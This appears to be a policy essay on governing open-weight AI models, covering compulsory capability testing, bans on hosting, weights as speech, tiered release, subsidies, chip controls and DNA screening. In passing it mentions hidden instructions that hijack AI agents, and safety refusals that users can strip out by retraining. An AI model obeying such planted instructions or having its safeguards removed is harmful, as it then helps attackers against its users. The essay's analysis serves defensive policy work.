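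David Sacks, the former White House AI official, called compulsory testing "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues and that China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). A legal deadline for the tests would limit the delay. China does screen models before public release, but mainly for political content.

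Any threshold for testing will also become outdated. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, would not have covered Kimi K3 in July 2026 but would have covered GLM-5.3 in August. If it never changed, it would eventually cover ordinary models that add nothing to what criminals already have. Congress could instead define the dangerous ability in law and have the regulator update the test every year.

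Compulsory testing would be easier to justify if test scores predicted how much a model helps real attackers. Researchers could apply a proposed rule to past releases and check whether the models it would have blocked later caused more harm than the ones it would have allowed.

### One test applied to three models

One possible rule would require anyone publishing a model in the United States to run a short screening test first. A model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench, or above a similar threshold in biology, would then undergo full testing, which would also cover retrained versions of it. The model would fail if its retrained versions would help attackers substantially more than any model already public.

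Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights to answer customer complaints in Swahili. The model would almost certainly score far below the threshold, so the start-up would pay only for the screening. But an image generator that people use to make abuse images would pass just as easily. Bommasani and colleagues saw the same problem in licensing based on computing power. That misuse needs separate rules on training data and on sites that share fine-tuned versions.

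Next, suppose a large successor to Amazon's Ergo model scores 60%, and Amazon wants to publish it. Amazon can still change the model or hold it back when the full tests begin. If retrained versions are no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, blocking the release would protect almost nobody. If they give novices serious help with biological weapons and no public model does, the case for blocking the release is strong.

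Delay would also have drawbacks. If Ergo's successor would otherwise trail the best closed models by 177 days, as Ergo did, a 60-day wait would increase the gap to 237 days. Some users would choose a Chinese model instead, and Just Security warns that shutting down American open models could spread Chinese ones around the world.

Kimi K3 was already online as a service when government testers published their results, and it scored too low to trigger full testing. Its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, probably would trigger it. If K3.1 Pro failed, the government could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

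Fast testing helps only if officials publish the results. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department withheld the results for months.

### Reaching hosts and clouds

MacCarthy argues that a ban could still restrict a dangerous model after its release. Many people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. He accepts that some criminals would still get copies, but points out that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still obtain them. Under a ban, the model would circulate only illegally, and ordinary businesses would avoid it.

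How well a ban works depends on the model's size. Most criminals would have to rent servers to run Kimi K3, and a cloud company could refuse or investigate. A smaller model can run on a laptop, and its files are easier to pass around. The 4chan study found that files can remain available on an archive after the original site deletes them. A ban would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders, so it makes most sense for large, dangerous models when defenders have a good substitute.

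Lighter duties could apply to every hosted model. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes common standards for cloud companies and coding platforms, which would cover weaknesses such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. The government's standards institute cannot make its guidelines binding, but government contracts can require companies to follow them. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, and it now says in its documentation it has not evaluated such models.

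The Commerce Department can also keep risky foreign technology out of the US market. It used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in 2025 against a category of Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. It could use the same power to stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models. But the power concerns foreign control, so it would not cover an equally dangerous American model.

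Export controls on open weights fit the problem less well. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026) thinks such controls can work only at the right chokepoints, as discussed in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

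Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. To justify strict duties on these companies, a government would need to know how much misuse takes place on rented machines. Investigators who trace an attack could record whether it used them. The duties could also hurt open developers indirectly, if a host dropped small laboratories' models because checking them cost more than they earned.

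These rules would not reach foreign hosts. MacCarthy hopes for an agreement with China and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet US safety rules to enter the American market. Until there is such an agreement, legal obligations on American companies can make a banned model less convenient to use but not unavailable.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

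A limit on publishing weights could fail in US courts if weights count as speech, which the First Amendment protects. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, publish encryption software. Two courts ruled for him, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion and the case was settled, but other courts have used similar reasoning.

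*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from program code. A programmer can read and understand a short program, but even an expert needs a computer to interpret billions of numbers. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something. Being able to learn about a model by examining its weights does not make them speech, just as being able to learn about a padlock by taking it apart does not make the padlock speech.

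Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest. Even then, the government could restrict publication if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more than necessary. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. But they classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which US courts treat with particular suspicion.

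Barthold (2026) takes a broader view of the protection in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Americans have a right to receive what models produce and that choosing training data and safeguards is a form of editorial control. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts accepted that, a restriction on the models would have to pass their strictest test.

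In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the question as open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. US courts have generally required permit systems for speech to have clear criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge. These protections would also answer much of Sacks's complaint about queues.

Whether a ban survives in court could depend on what the government tests for. Preventing cyberattacks is a purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, but *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes measuring whether a model repeats the Chinese government's positions, such as its denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A ban based on that result would be much harder to defend, even on Rozenshtein's view.

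### Opening a model in tiers

Tiered release is a middle option between publishing a model to everyone and publishing it to no one. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a system in which most models could remain open. Only vetted researchers could download the most dangerous ones, after checks like those UK Biobank makes on scientists who apply for its medical data. Other people could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled system that prevents users from copying the weights.

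A licence cannot enforce these tiers by itself. Chinese researchers reportedly used Meta's open models for military work, which the licence prohibited. Vetting reduces the risk of a leak, but the risk grows with the number of people who receive the weights. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000.

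A sandbox makes leaks less likely but may not allow every kind of research. It also costs money to run, and the Centre expects developers to invest in it, so a small non-profit laboratory might release nothing instead. The Centre's case would be stronger with a trial that gave similar research teams either a sandbox or the full weights and compared what they achieved. Records of past leaks from vetted programmes would help show how many people a developer can safely admit.

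### Paying for safer open models

Closed developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. They want to work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting it on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect them from lawsuits over misuse.

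Businesses could then plan around future American models, and hosts would compete to offer them cheaply. But smaller open developers might lose customers to free models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The closed developers could also publish models too weak to matter, unless the law defined "capable", for example by limiting how far a model may trail the company's best. Developers could use cooperation on security to hide price fixing.

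Congress would need examples of useful cooperation that antitrust law has prevented. If there are few, companies will gain little from the safe harbour and will not give up much revenue for it.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes using public money instead. The government would promise to pay American developers for open models that met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models, which would give American open developers a legal way to learn from them.

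A government promise to pay for lasting safeguards could fix the weak incentive to develop them, because ordinary customers do not pay for that benefit. The promise would work only if the safety standard measured how well a model resists retraining. Otherwise, taxpayers could spend billions on refusals that users can remove within hours.

### Controls on chips and distillation

Restricting chips and distillation would slow foreign developers before they have a model to publish. If open models fell further behind closed ones, defenders would have more time to prepare. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which would tighten chip export rules and their enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and used computing clusters in Thailand, so controls on shipments to China would not be enough.

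A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish model weights, so tighter chip controls might slow their next models but also encourage them to publish the ones they finish.

An overly broad rule on distillation could hurt American open developers. The industry letter of July 2026, which Willison quotes, defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. A narrower rule could target fake accounts and large-scale evasion of a developer's limits. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends taking complaints about intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country, rather than using national security powers.

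The evidence that distillation matters this much is disputed. Moonshot denies distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. If similar models trained with and without a closed model's answers were almost equally capable, stopping distillation would give defenders little extra time.

### Defences that work against any model

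Under DNA order screening, companies that make synthetic DNA would check their customers and look for dangerous sequences in orders. Screening could stop an attacker whether they got help from an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and it places no duty on AI developers. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends tighter controls on laboratory equipment, chemical ingredients and sensitive biological databases.

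Nearly every supplier has to screen its orders, because if 19 out of 20 companies do, an attacker can look for the twentieth. A government could measure the protection by placing disguised test orders and counting how many suppliers refuse them. Suppliers and legitimate laboratories would bear the cost of screening, so public funding might persuade reluctant companies to join.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent is faster patching. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, also wants defenders to have better models first, but this helps only if they install the patches. Hospitals and small firms may need someone to install them. A government could pay for this more easily than it could control every downloaded model.

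The effect of an open release depends partly on how quickly users install patches, so regulators could measure real patching times and use them to decide how long defenders should have a model before its weights become public. For biology, they could make the release of a dangerous model depend on how many test orders DNA suppliers catch. Developers and users of open models would then have a reason to support better defences, because these would allow earlier releases.
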